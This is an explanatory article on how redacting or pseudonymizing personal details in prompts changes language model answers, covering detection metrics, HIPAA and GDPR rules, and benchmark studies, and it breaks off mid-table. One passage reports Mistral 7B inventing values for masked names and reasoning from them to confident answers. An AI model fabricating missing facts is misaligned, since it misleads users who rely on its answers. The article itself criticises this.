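# How redacting or pseudonymizing text changes what language models conclude and how well they work

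## What redaction and pseudonymization do to a text

Redaction and pseudonymization alter a text so that readers cannot easily tell whom it concerns. Redaction replaces details with blanks or with the same generic marker for every detail, such as [REDACTED]. Pseudonymization replaces each detail with a consistent stand-in, and a separately kept key turns the stand-ins back into the originals. Hospitals, law firms, banks and employers now do this to text before sending it to a large language model. The model answers from the altered text, so its answer can be less accurate or less prejudiced, and sometimes the alteration hides a fact that called for a warning.

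Identifiers are details that point to a person. A name does so directly, while an age or a postcode does so only in combination with other details. Researchers call the second kind quasi-identifiers. De-identification, a term most common with patient records, means finding identifiers and removing or replacing them. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified text is about.

### One message in five versions

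Suppose a school nurse types this into a model: "Anna Keller, 15, of Leeds, was prescribed isotretinoin on 3 March and thinks she is pregnant." Isotretinoin is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so a good answer opens with an urgent warning. The girl's name, age, city and prescription date could help to identify her.

| Method | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Redaction | [REDACTED], [REDACTED], of [REDACTED], was prescribed isotretinoin on [REDACTED] and thinks she is pregnant. |
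| Generalization | A teenager from a city in England was prescribed isotretinoin in early spring and thinks she is pregnant. |
| Numbered placeholders | [PERSON_1], [AGE_1], of [CITY_1], was prescribed isotretinoin on [DATE_1] and thinks she is pregnant. |
| Surrogates | Emily Hart, 17, of Bristol, was prescribed isotretinoin on 9 April and thinks she is pregnant. |
| Partial masking | A### K#####, 1#, of L####, was prescribed isotretinoin on # March and thinks she is pregnant. |

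Generalization, which some papers call abstraction, replaces a detail with a broader description. A placeholder is a visible stand-in, numbered if different people get different labels. A surrogate is a false value that looks like original text. Partial masking blanks some characters and leaves the rest.

Every version keeps the drug and the pregnancy, so the model can still give the warning. The redacted version removes the age, so nothing in it shows that the patient is a child, even though a nurse has to handle a pregnant 15-year-old differently from a pregnant woman of 30. "Teenager" keeps most of the information about her age, though it also covers 19-year-olds. The partly masked version happens to keep just as much, since "1#" can only mean 10 to 19, but it also reveals her initials and the length of her surname. The surrogate version reads like an ordinary message, so the model cannot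 tell that the age is false. If the software had picked 24, the model would have confidently answered a question about an adult.

If the text also included the sentence "Her sister Clara drove her to the clinic," numbered placeholders would keep the two sisters apart. A single generic marker would give both the same label, and in a long text with six or seven people, the reader would soon lose track of who did what.

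Software can also hide details that identify nobody, which is called over-redaction. If it mistakes "isotretinoin" for a surname and blanks it, the remaining text is a routine question about a possible pregnancy.

### From detection to restoration

The usual set-up has five steps, each of which can go wrong: software finds the identifiers, replaces them, stores the key linking the replacements to the originals, sends the altered text to the model, and puts the originals back into the model's answer.

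Detection relies on two old techniques. Regular expressions are patterns that match text in a fixed format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Named-entity recognition uses a trained program to label words as people, places or organizations. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg et al., 2025) calls named-entity recognition a cornerstone of the field but stresses that it struggles with implicit identifiers. A phrase like "the only midwife on the island" can identify someone without containing a name for the program to find.

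Detection is measured by recall, the share of identifiers that the software catches, and precision, the share of hidden items that are identifiers. Suppose a letter contains 20 identifiers, and the software hides 24 items, of which 18 are identifiers. Recall is 18/20, or 90%, and two identifiers leak. Precision is 18/24, or 75%, because the software also hid six harmless details, perhaps including the name of a drug. Many papers combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.82. F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, but a privacy officer cares more about leaks, and a doctor who needs the drug names cares more about what was wrongly hidden.

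The measured accuracy of redaction software depends heavily on the text used to test it. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several designs at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup on 100 invented résumés. Regular expressions, plus a search for the applicant's own name, caught 88.9% of 900 identifiers but missed every referee's name. Adding named-entity recognition caught all 900, and the fastest design that used it took about 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for a typical model call. The software also kept every job-related term, but only because the team had written a list of exceptions. Without the list, it mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. The perfect score is weak evidence about real documents, because all the résumés shared one layout and took their referees' names from a pool of five.

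Real hospital notes are much harder to redact. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. A similar combination of entity recognition and regular expressions reached 77.3% recall at 34.4% precision. Roughly two of every three things it hid were harmless, because it labelled medications, diagnoses and body parts as entities. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model instructed to redact the notes itself, reached 96.0% recall at 88.3% precision, which still left about two identifiers per note unredacted.

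Many of the identifiers the model missed were local, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building. When the instructions listed such categories, the model caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed, but it also hid more clinical content, and precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%.

Some of the apparent mistakes were correct redactions. The models had hidden 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them found that all 49 were identifiers. Recall and precision are only as reliable as the labels they are calculated from, and people do not fully agree on what to label. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, had 85 people redact documents and compared the results with their own labels. Agreement was 89.4% for details that the team considered sensitive everywhere, and 47.7% for details whose sensitivity depends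 on context, such as a phone number that is harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a medical record.

Replacement can distort a text even when detection is perfect. Yashwant and colleagues' design gives each distinct string its own number, so "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1] and a later "Andre" becomes [PERSON_2], which makes one man look like two. By the same logic, a father and son with the same name would get the same number and look like one person. Surrogates introduce other errors, such as a discharge date that falls before the admission date.

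The key pairs each stand-in with its original ("[PERSON_1] = Anna Keller") and stays with the sender. Anyone who holds both the key and the altered text can read the original, so the key needs as much protection as the message. Plain redaction has no usable key, because if the answer reads "[REDACTED] should see a doctor today", nothing shows which of the four blanks "[REDACTED]" refers to.

The next step is the query, when the model may lack a fact it needs or guess what the blank contained. The following sections are mostly about this step.

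The last step, restoration, is a search-and-replace that works only where the model has copied the stand-in exactly. If the model writes a variant such as "Person 1", or translates the placeholder while answering in French, the original text isn't restored. Failures with surrogates are harder to notice. Suppose the model counts six weeks from the surrogate date of Emily Hart's prescription, 9 April, and recommends a test on 21 May. The key contains 9 April but not 21 May, so the nurse receives 21 May instead of the correct date, 14 April.

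### What the law asks for

There is a practical reason and a legal reason to alter text. The practical reason is that a prompt goes to the model's provider and often into logs and debugging records, and every copy must be protected.

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with patient information. The restrictions end once the information is de-identified. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains two ways to get there. An expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. Or the hospital can follow the Safe Harbor list and remove 18 kinds of identifier, for the patient and also for relatives, employers and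 household members:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people share them;
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89, which may go into a single category of "90 or older";
- phone and fax numbers, email and web addresses, and IP addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers;
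- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. If an American clinic held the message about Anna, it would have to remove her name, her city and the day. It could keep her age, the drug and the pregnancy, since diagnoses and treatments are not on the list. A system that blanks every age goes further than Safe Harbor requires, and in this message the age is the most harmful detail to lose. HHS acknowledges that de-identification loses information and may make the result less useful. It also allows the hospital to keep a key linking codes to patients, provided that the code does not derive from information about the patient (initials plus a birth year would not qualify) and that the hospital does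 not disclose how to reverse it.

HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026, mainly to give patients faster access to their records and make it easier for those who care for them to share information. The changes take effect on 19 January 2027, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026).

Whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies depends on whether anyone can still link the data to a person, rather than on such a list. The European Data Protection Board's page *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* describes pseudonymization as a safeguard that weakens this link without fully removing it. Anonymization removes it, and only anonymous data fall outside the law. A clinic that sends placeholders to a model and keeps the key is therefore still handling personal data.

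The law is less settled for a recipient without the key. According to a summary by IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymized data can be personal data in certain circumstances. The same text could therefore be personal data for the clinic but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the patient. Two months later the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but the member states refused. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reports that their position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not yet done, so the old text of the GDPR still applies in late 2026.

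### Three effects that are easy to confuse

When a model answers differently after redaction, the obvious explanation is lost information, such as the fact that Anna is 15, but there are two others.

Language models learn from their training text to associate names with sex, ethnicity, nationality and class, and to associate the names of famous people and companies with facts about them. Hiding a name removes those associations. This may make a judgment of a job applicant fairer. It may also stop a model from recalling what happened to a company's share price, which is useful in a test of forecasting but unhelpful to someone who wants to know about the company.

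The marker itself also carries information. [REDACTED] shows that somebody considered the detail sensitive, and it makes a text look like a court file or a leaked memo. A label such as [AGE_1] reveals what kind of fact is missing. These markers may make a model more cautious or more formal, or lead it to discuss the missing detail, even when that detail is irrelevant to the question.

Comparing the original with a version full of [REDACTED] markers measures all three effects together, so separating them requires more versions. Changing only the name, from Anna Keller to Emily Hart, replaces one set of associations with another but keeps the sentence complete and free of markers. Rewriting the sentence without a name ("A 15-year-old from Leeds was prescribed...") removes the name and its associations without adding a marker. Any further change in the model's output when [REDACTED] replaces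 the name therefore comes from the marker. Few experiments include all of these versions, so interpreting a result requires knowing which ones were compared.

### How studies measure the change

The basic design tests a model on the same items with and without the identifiers. Using the same items controls for differences in difficulty and shows changes that the average can hide. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly on the original text and 780 after redaction. That drop of two percentage points could mean that 20 answers went from right to wrong, or that 120 did while another 100 went from wrong to right. In the second case, redaction changed at least 220 answers. Models can also answer the same text differently on two runs, so a careful study repeats the test on the unaltered text to see how many answers change by chance.

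Task accuracy is the most direct measure, but it requires a known right answer, such as a diagnosis code or the outcome of a case. For open-ended answers, researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that picks the better of two answers. Its preference is weaker evidence than accuracy because it may favour the answer that addresses Anna by name for sounding warmer, even if the medical advice is the same.

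A judge can also check for particular facts, and its decisions are then easier to verify. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) split 514 texts into 8,053 small factual statements and used a model to decide which of them a reader could still infer after redaction. Compared with manual labels, the model wrongly judged 1.45% of statements impossible to infer and 2.62% possible to infer. The most secure method tested, two rounds of rewriting by the 2025 model GPT-5 mini, scored 80.9% for removing sensitive statements and 37.6% for keeping the rest. These scores describe only the text, and whether a model then gives a worse answer depends on whether the question needed any of the missing statements.

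Text similarity is the easiest measure to compute and the least informative. It compares the wording of two answers, or a numerical representation of their meaning, usually treating the answer to the unredacted text as the standard. "Stop taking the isotretinoin and call your doctor" and "Keep taking the isotretinoin and call your doctor" share seven of their eight words, but the second could do serious harm. A high score therefore does not show that an answer is right. A correct answer can also score low, because redacting a name should change an answer that was based on a prejudice about that name.

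## What models get wrong when names, dates and numbers are masked

Masking a detail can hurt a model's answer only if the question depends on that detail. The model may then be unable to connect two mentions of the same person or object, find a value it needs for a calculation, or use what it learned about a name in training. A replacement that prevents one of these problems often does not prevent the others.

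Links are the easiest to preserve. Suppose Ana holds a red ball, Ben a blue one and Cara a green one. Ana and Ben swap, then Ben and Cara swap, so Cara ends up with the red ball. With numbered placeholders, the model still answers correctly that [PERSON_3] has the red ball, and the key turns that back into Cara. If every name becomes [NAME], the puzzle can't be solved, because both swaps read "[NAME] and [NAME] swap".

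Numbering the placeholders does not let a model calculate with the values they hide. For example, a customer owes £480 by 3 March but pays on 24 March, and the contract adds 2% for each full week of delay. The fee for three weeks is 6%, or £28.80. A model that sees only [AMOUNT_1], [DATE_1] and [DATE_2] in place of the amount and dates can explain the method but cannot work out the fee. Putting the original values back into the model's answer does not supply the fee either, because the key contains only the values that were masked, and the fee was not one of them.

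Masking place names prevents a model from using what it knows about those places, even when a text has no numbers and only one person. For example, a model might be asked, "Marta is flying from Leeds to Reykjavik. Will her charger fit the sockets?" The answer is no, because British plugs don't fit Icelandic sockets. Placeholders show that the two cities are different but hide which countries they are in. If the software replaces Reykjavik with Dublin, where British plugs do fit, the model will confidently say yes.

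### Film reviews, school maths and swapped books

The clearest measurements of these losses are dated, because they come from 2024 models. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The study's software replaced names, places, organizations, dates, times, account numbers, email addresses, titles of creative works and some quantities with unnumbered placeholders such as [NAME] and [DATE], so two people in the same text got the same label.

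The table gives Claude's accuracy in percent. For the last column, the team hid fewer types of detail, leaving in those the task depended on.

| Task | Items with something to hide | Original | Fully masked | Partly masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 82% | 95.8 | 95.5 | not tested |
| Judging causes in short stories | 91% | 69.0 | 63.0 | not tested |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 25% | 98.7 | 91.2 | not tested |
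| Ordering seven objects from clues | 51% | 83.5 | 64.7 | not tested |
| Questions on long passages (DROP) | 100% | 92.1 | 54.2 | 79.3 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 89% | 96.9 | 44.6 | 90.1 |
| Working out dates | 100% | 92.8 | 40.6 | 86.3 |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 93.0 |

Sentiment hardly changed for any of the three models, since a reviewer's opinion is in words like "tedious" and not in the director's name. Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023) had earlier found the same in much smaller models. For *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, they trained classifiers on film reviews with placeholders or surrogates in place of the names, and the F1 score fell from 88.4 to between 87.7 and 88.2. The drop was larger for summaries of news articles, whose score for word overlap with a reference summary fell from 42.8 to 41.9 with the best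 method and to 36.0 with the worst.

The opposite extreme is a puzzle in which seven friends each buy a book and then swap repeatedly. After masking, every swap reads "[NAME] and [NAME] swap books". The software also mistook *Lolita* and *Frankenstein* for people, and "the end of the semester" for a date. GPT-4o scored 0% on these puzzles and Claude 4.8%, both below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven options, probably because they didn't guess. In an example that Pal and colleagues print, both models respond that information is missing and give no answer.

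Claude's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems recovered from 44.6% to 90.1% when the software hid only names, places and organizations. So most of the damage came from hiding values such as times and quantities, rather than names. Masking also cut GPT-4o's score from 57.6% to 25.5%, but that starting figure is oddly low for a model that scored above 90% on DROP and on the date questions. The problem was probably in the set-up or the marking.

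Some of the smaller losses in the table are misleading because they are averaged over many items that masking left unchanged. Only a quarter of the three-object puzzles contained anything to mask. If Claude did as well as before on the rest, its overall drop of 7.5 points means a drop of about 30 points on the masked puzzles. Pal and colleagues still class this task as low impact, along with a word-order task in which masking changed just 4% of the items. The sentiment result does not have this problem, because masking changed most of the reviews.

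While the other two models pointed out the missing information, Mistral 7B sometimes assigned its own values to the [NAME] tags and reasoned from them to an answer. Pal and colleagues use this to explain why masking seemed to hurt Mistral less, and why its score rose on a few tasks. That may be part of the reason, but Mistral's scores also had less room to fall. On the five-object ordering puzzles, where guessing gives 20%, it scored 24.4% without masking and 26.0% with it.

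This behaviour also shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure, because answering "cannot tell" scores zero while an invented value is sometimes right by luck. If someone masks a contract and then asks about a deadline, "cannot tell" is a far more useful answer than an invented date.

Training on masked text can recover some of the loss. One task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, which is harder when masking makes "Who is the mayor of London?" and "Who is the mayor of Paris?" identical. BART, a small model from 2019, fell from 90.4% to 83.8% on masked pairs, but reached 88.5% when it had also trained on masked text. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, masking lowered its score from 74.9 to 60.2. Training on masked text lowered it further, to 57.7, probably because training can't help much when the answer itself is masked.

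### Numbered placeholders on eleven benchmarks

Unnumbered placeholders destroy the links between mentions, so the results of Pal and colleagues are close to a worst case. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave each distinct detail its own numbered placeholder and restored the originals in the answers before scoring them. They tested five models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Teuken-7B) on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks.

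Most scores fell by a few points. GPT-4o mini dropped from 63% to 55% on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic and professional questions, and from 74% to 72% on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The team left out mathematics and programming, reasoning that such questions rarely contain personal details, but Pal and colleagues had found some of the largest losses on this kind of task.

Scores fell sharply on one benchmark, RGB, in which the model must find the answer to a question in retrieved passages, some of them irrelevant. GPT-4o mini fell from 80% to 32% and Qwen2.5-72B from 82% to 38%. The amount of masking does not explain this drop. RGB inputs contained 79 masked details on average. Inputs from MuSR, which tests reasoning over long invented stories such as murder mysteries, contained 67, yet MuSR scores barely changed. Deußer and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation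 across the benchmarks between the number of masked details and the drop in score.

MuSR's characters are fictional, which explains part of the difference. A model has no information about the suspects beyond what is in the story, and numbered placeholders still distinguish them, so masking removes very little. RGB's questions are about real events, but the collapse there is still puzzling because the answer is supposed to be in the passages. If [PERSON_4] wins the prize in a passage, the model can answer [PERSON_4], and the key can be used to restore the real name.

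Mismatched placeholders are one possible cause of the collapse. The question and the passage may have named the same event in slightly different words and received different numbers, or the model may have copied a placeholder inexactly, so that the original text could not be restored. Deußer and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of concrete names, but their experiment does not separate that from failures like these.

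Masking instead raised most models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70% to 78%, Teuken-7B from 45% to 51% and Qwen2.5-72B from 69% to 74%. According to the paper's text, all five models did as well or better after masking, but its table shows GPT-4o mini falling from 61% to 60%. The team suggests that names trigger false associations from training and that masking prevents this.

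This is plausible, but the one TruthfulQA item printed in the paper is a counterexample. Asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, the model correctly named the United Kingdom. After the software hid "Europe", the model answered with an unfilled template, "[COUNTRY NAME]".

Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025) found better evidence that masking names makes a model rely less on memory in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*. They gave seven models conversations about topics such as films and books, each with a fact to use in the reply, and measured how closely the reply matched that fact. All seven models stuck more closely to the supplied facts when numbered placeholders replaced the names. The gain was 0.3 points for the smallest DeepSeek model and 6.0 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025. Researchers also hide company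 names in forecasting tests to make models rely less on memory.

Deußer and colleagues also compared five kinds of replacement, using GPT-4o mini on three of the benchmarks. On MuSR, the model scored 70% with numbered placeholders, 58% with unnumbered type labels such as [CITY], and 52% when every detail was replaced with the same generic marker. Consistent random strings, such as "Xj92Lp" for London, did about as well as numbered placeholders or slightly worse. Partial masking did too, except on RGB, where it did much worse.

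The original MuSR score is 73% in the text but 70% in the main table, so the numbered placeholders lower it by either three points or zero. Either way, the gap between the numbered placeholders and the generic marker is large.

Giving different people different labels helps the model reason. The team concludes that reversible methods work better than irreversible ones, but reversibility itself cannot help the model reason, because the model never sees the key. Reversibility helps later, when the marking script looks for the original name in the answer, and this may account for some of the 18-point gap.

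*MemPrivacy* (2026) reports tests of three memory systems, which store facts about a user for later conversations, all running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The systems worked better with placeholders that showed the type of the hidden detail than with untyped ones, and better with untyped ones than with irreversible masking.

Deußer and colleagues put a short or a long notice before the masked text, warning that some context might be missing and asking for the best possible answer. GPT-4o mini's scores stayed about the same. This is hardly surprising for lost values, since a notice cannot supply a missing date. Accuracy scores don't show whether a notice makes a model more willing to say that information is missing.

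### When the software hides the Earth

Much of the text masked in these experiments doesn't identify anyone. In a grade-school science question about what causes a solar eclipse, Deußer and colleagues' software replaced "Earth" with [LOC_1] and "Sun" with [LOC_2], but left "Moon" unmasked. In the correct option, the Moon then blocked [LOC_1] from [LOC_2], but the model chose the option in which the shadow of [LOC_1] falls on [LOC_2].

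The question is still solvable after masking, although the team presents it as a case where masking can make the right answer impossible to identify. A solar eclipse involves only the Sun, the Moon and the Earth, so the two placeholders must be the Earth and the Sun. The correct option makes sense whichever is which, but the shadow option does not, because the Earth cannot cast a shadow on the Sun.

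A question from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, describes an infertile man and asks which class of proteins is likely to carry a mutation. The software labelled three of the four answer options as products and hid them. It also changed "his wife" to "Azalea Kahler", although the method is supposed to insert placeholders, not invented names. The model responded that it could not read the options and leaned towards A, the only one left. The marking script counted A as correct, and the team describes the result as a lucky improvement, but the reference answer they print is C, so the model was wrong both with and without masking.

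In another example, the model's score changed even though its answer didn't. The question was about the weight and mass of a rover on Mars, and the model chose D both times. It scored zero before masking, when it wrote out the full option, and one after masking, when it wrote only the letter.

Scoring problems of this sort may be common in the study. Gemma-2-27B scored 94% on the medical exam questions but 29% on grade-school science, and all five models scored 25% or less on BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning benchmark that contains the rover question. These scores suggest that the scripts rejected many correct answers because of their format. Differences of two or three points between original and masked text are therefore weak evidence that masking had an effect. The drops on RGB are too large to dismiss this way, although its scoring also depends on matching the answer to an expected string.

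Over-redaction also makes a drop in benchmark scores hard to interpret. Privacy rules don't require masking "Earth" or the name of a class of proteins, and the patient in an exam question is fictional. A drop on such questions measures the effect of masking everything that looks like a name, which is usually larger than the effect of masking only what identifies a person. But benchmarks can also understate the harm from redaction, because few of their questions depend on personal details. For example, the answer to the school nurse's message in the previous section depends on the patient's age, but no grade-school science question depends on a detail like that.

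Precision counts a hidden drug name and a hidden weekday as equal mistakes, so it is not enough on its own. Yashwant and colleagues also reported how many job-related terms survived masking, which is more informative but requires someone to make a new list of important terms for each task.

Redaction software often masks dates that aren't private. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) tested Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source redaction software, on 1,124 queries written by a language model. Presidio caught every date of birth, but only 51% of the dates it flagged were dates of birth, because its detector flags dates of every kind. This protects privacy, but it can remove the date a model needs to answer a question about a deadline. Jathanna's own software tries to distinguish topics from personal details. For example, it leaves "Wyoming" in a question about the state's tax benefits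 but replaces it in a sentence about where someone lives.

A redaction with the wrong label removes a fact and can also mislead the model. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) give an example in which their redaction software turns a doctor's remark about a 54-year-old woman into "this is a [DATE] female". A reader would assume that a date was missing. Safe Harbor permits keeping the age.

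The benchmark of Brynjólfsson and colleagues tests how well software can hide what is sensitive and leave the rest. Frontier models with access to tools performed best, but they are still far from solving the task, with a mean score of 0.71.

### Letters, advice and other open-ended answers

Most people ask a chatbot for a letter or for advice about a situation they describe, rather than for answers to multiple-choice questions. Letters and advice have no answer key to grade them against.

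*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's answers to prompts with and without numbered placeholders. The model, Qwen 3.5 4B, also judged which answer was better. It preferred the answer to the original 78% of the time on 50 prompts full of personal details, and 80% of the time on 50 configuration files and code snippets containing passwords and access keys. Because Qwen was judging its own answers, the team repeated the first test on 20 prompts with a judge from another model family, Llama 3.2 3B, which preferred the answer to the original 75% of the time.

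The direction of the effect is clear, but the percentages are imprecise. With 50 prompts, a result of 78% is consistent with a true rate of about 65% to 87%, and the range is wider with 20 prompts. A preference rate also doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was. Agyemang and colleagues call the loss of quality modest, but the same figures could result whether each masked answer had one slightly vaguer sentence or most of them were useless.

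The paper does not mention whether the software replaced the placeholders with the original details before the judge saw the answers. This matters a great deal for personal writing, because a cover letter signed "[PERSON_1]" looks broken but may be good once the name is put back. If the placeholders were left in, the comparison would partly measure their effect on the judge's ratings.

What the user wants from the answer also matters. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements and removed one statement at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, answered each version, and a reward model, trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, scored the results. The scores have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only when compared with each other.

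When the user wanted a concrete task done, removing information about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points on average. Removing health information raised it by 0.19 points, so these tasks apparently didn't depend on that information. In personal conversations, removing health information lowered the score by 5.78 points, and removing information about relationships lowered it by only 2.07.

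Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the statements with invented ones. For health information in concrete tasks, this scored 14.04 points worse than removing the information, because the model built its answer around the invented condition as if it were true, whereas leaving a condition out may not affect the answer. Replacement did slightly better than removal in personal conversations (by 1.64 points), where it kept the reply sympathetic, and for financial problems (by 1.33), where a made-up figure still let the model demonstrate the calculation.

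These averages cover six kinds of request and seven kinds of information. An even split would give each combination about 46 statements, and the rarer combinations must have fewer. The gaps of 14 points are therefore more believable than those of one or two.

Jathanna reports a much more favourable result for invented values. Queries with invented values scored 94.9% for similarity in meaning to the originals, while queries with Presidio's placeholders scored 81.6%. But no model had to answer the queries. Jathanna argues that the similarity score is a reliable stand-in for answer quality, which is doubtful given how invented health details affected Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers.

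### Do stronger models lose more?

Deußer and colleagues conclude that masking reduces the performance of more capable models more, because these models rely more on specific names. If this is right, the problem will get worse as models improve. The averages below, in percent, are recalculated from the scores in their table.

| Model | Original | Masked | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share lost without RGB |
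| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teuken-7B | 28.3 | 26.0 | 2.3 | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50.0 | 45.7 | 4.3 | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 57.7 | 6.8 | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.9 | 63.0 | 6.9 | 9.9% | 4.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B lost three times as many points as Teuken-7B, but the losses were similar as a share of each model's original score, at about 10% and 8%. Before any masking, Teuken scored zero on one benchmark and 1% on another, so its scores on those two could barely fall.

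RGB accounts for more than half of every model's loss. On that benchmark, the five models scored between 53% and 82% on the original text and between 31% and 39% on the masked text, with the stronger models falling further. Masking would produce this pattern if it made a fixed set of questions unanswerable, or impossible to mark correctly, for any model. Without RGB, the four better models lost between 3.7% and 4.7% of their scores, and the size of the loss didn't follow their order of ability.

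The older results fit this reading. On the maths problems of Pal and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B lost similar shares of their original scores (54% and 58%), although Claude lost 52 points and Mistral lost 26.

Some evidence suggests instead that masking hurts stronger models less. Sheikhi and colleagues had software rate how natural the replies sounded. Masking lowered the rating by 3.5 points for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, 2.2 for one with 14 billion and 1.9 for one with 32 billion. The Qwen models showed no such trend, and a natural-sounding reply isn't necessarily correct. Still, the claim that stronger models suffer more rests on five models and mostly on one benchmark, and it does not hold when the losses are expressed as percentages instead of points.

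None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026. The newest large model they tested on masked prompts is Gemini 2.5 Flash, so we don't know how much masking hurts the performance of the best current models. Some of the losses should be smaller now, because a model that reasons more carefully would probably solve the eclipse question and might notice that two placeholders refer to the same event.

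Some errors occur because masking removes values needed to answer the question. One of the MMLU-Pro questions gave the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and asked what had happened to the currency. Masking replaced both prices with placeholders. The model answered that a euro now cost more dollars, which could not be determined from the masked text, and then contradicted this by concluding that the euro had lost value. A better model would avoid the contradiction, but it could not work out which way the price had moved, so the best it could do is point out that the prices are missing.

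## How much a prompt can hide, and what to put in the gap

The question about the euro could not be answered without its two prices, but most prompts contain details that the answer does not depend on. Someone who wants a cover letter checked for typos doesn't need to include their home address. European privacy law has a principle called data minimization, which means collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) applied this principle by measuring how much of a prompt can be hidden before the answer gets worse.

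### Searching for the most private prompt that works

The method allows three actions for each detail: retain it, abstract it (that is, generalize it) or redact it. "Redact" here means inserting a tag such as [NAME1], so it corresponds to a numbered placeholder rather than a blank. The aim is to

> maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

where x is the original prompt, a is the list of actions, one per detail, and τ(x; a) is the altered prompt. F is the model that answers, R puts the original details back into its answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. In words: of all the altered prompts that still lead to a good enough answer, choose the one that reveals least.

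Suppose a user writes, "I'm Priya Shah, and I'm taking £640 to Lisbon for eight days in July. What should I pack, and how much can I spend a day?" The software flags her name, the city and the amount. It can treat each detail in three ways, which makes 27 possible prompts. To avoid trying them all, the method first changes one detail at a time.

| Detail | With a tag | With a generalization | Result |
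| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya Shah | Answer still good | Not needed | Tag |
| Lisbon | Fails, because the climate is unknown | "A city in southern Europe" works | Generalization |
| £640 | Fails, because there is nothing to divide by eight | "Several hundred pounds" fails too | Frozen |

A frozen detail stays in the prompt. The search starts from the most private version that remains: "I'm [NAME1], and I'm taking £640 to a city in southern Europe for eight days in July." The model can recommend light clothes and a budget of £80 a day, so the search stops.

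The search takes longer when one detail can stand in for another. If Priya had also mentioned Portugal, hiding either place would not spoil the answer, but hiding both would. The starting version would hide both and fail, so the search would relax one detail by one step at a time, trying the more private versions first, until one passed.

A small model trained for the purpose decides which of two prompts reveals less. It agreed with people's choices 71% of the time, and 89% of the time on pairs where at least four in five people agreed. GPT-4o decides whether an open-ended answer is good enough by checking that it addresses every key point or need in the user's message, using the answer to the original prompt as a reference. For multiple-choice questions, the model answering them has to pick the correct option five times out of five.

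The search is meant to show how much a perfect filter could remove. It cannot protect privacy in practice, because it sends the model the original prompt, or versions with only one detail changed, to find out what it can hide.

### What nine models could spare

Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models on 315 open-ended prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they contained many personal details, and on 218 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical exams) and CaseHOLD (court rulings). The figures are percentages of all the details the software flagged.

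| Model | Open-ended: tag | Open-ended: generalized | Open-ended: kept | Multiple choice: tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 91.3 |
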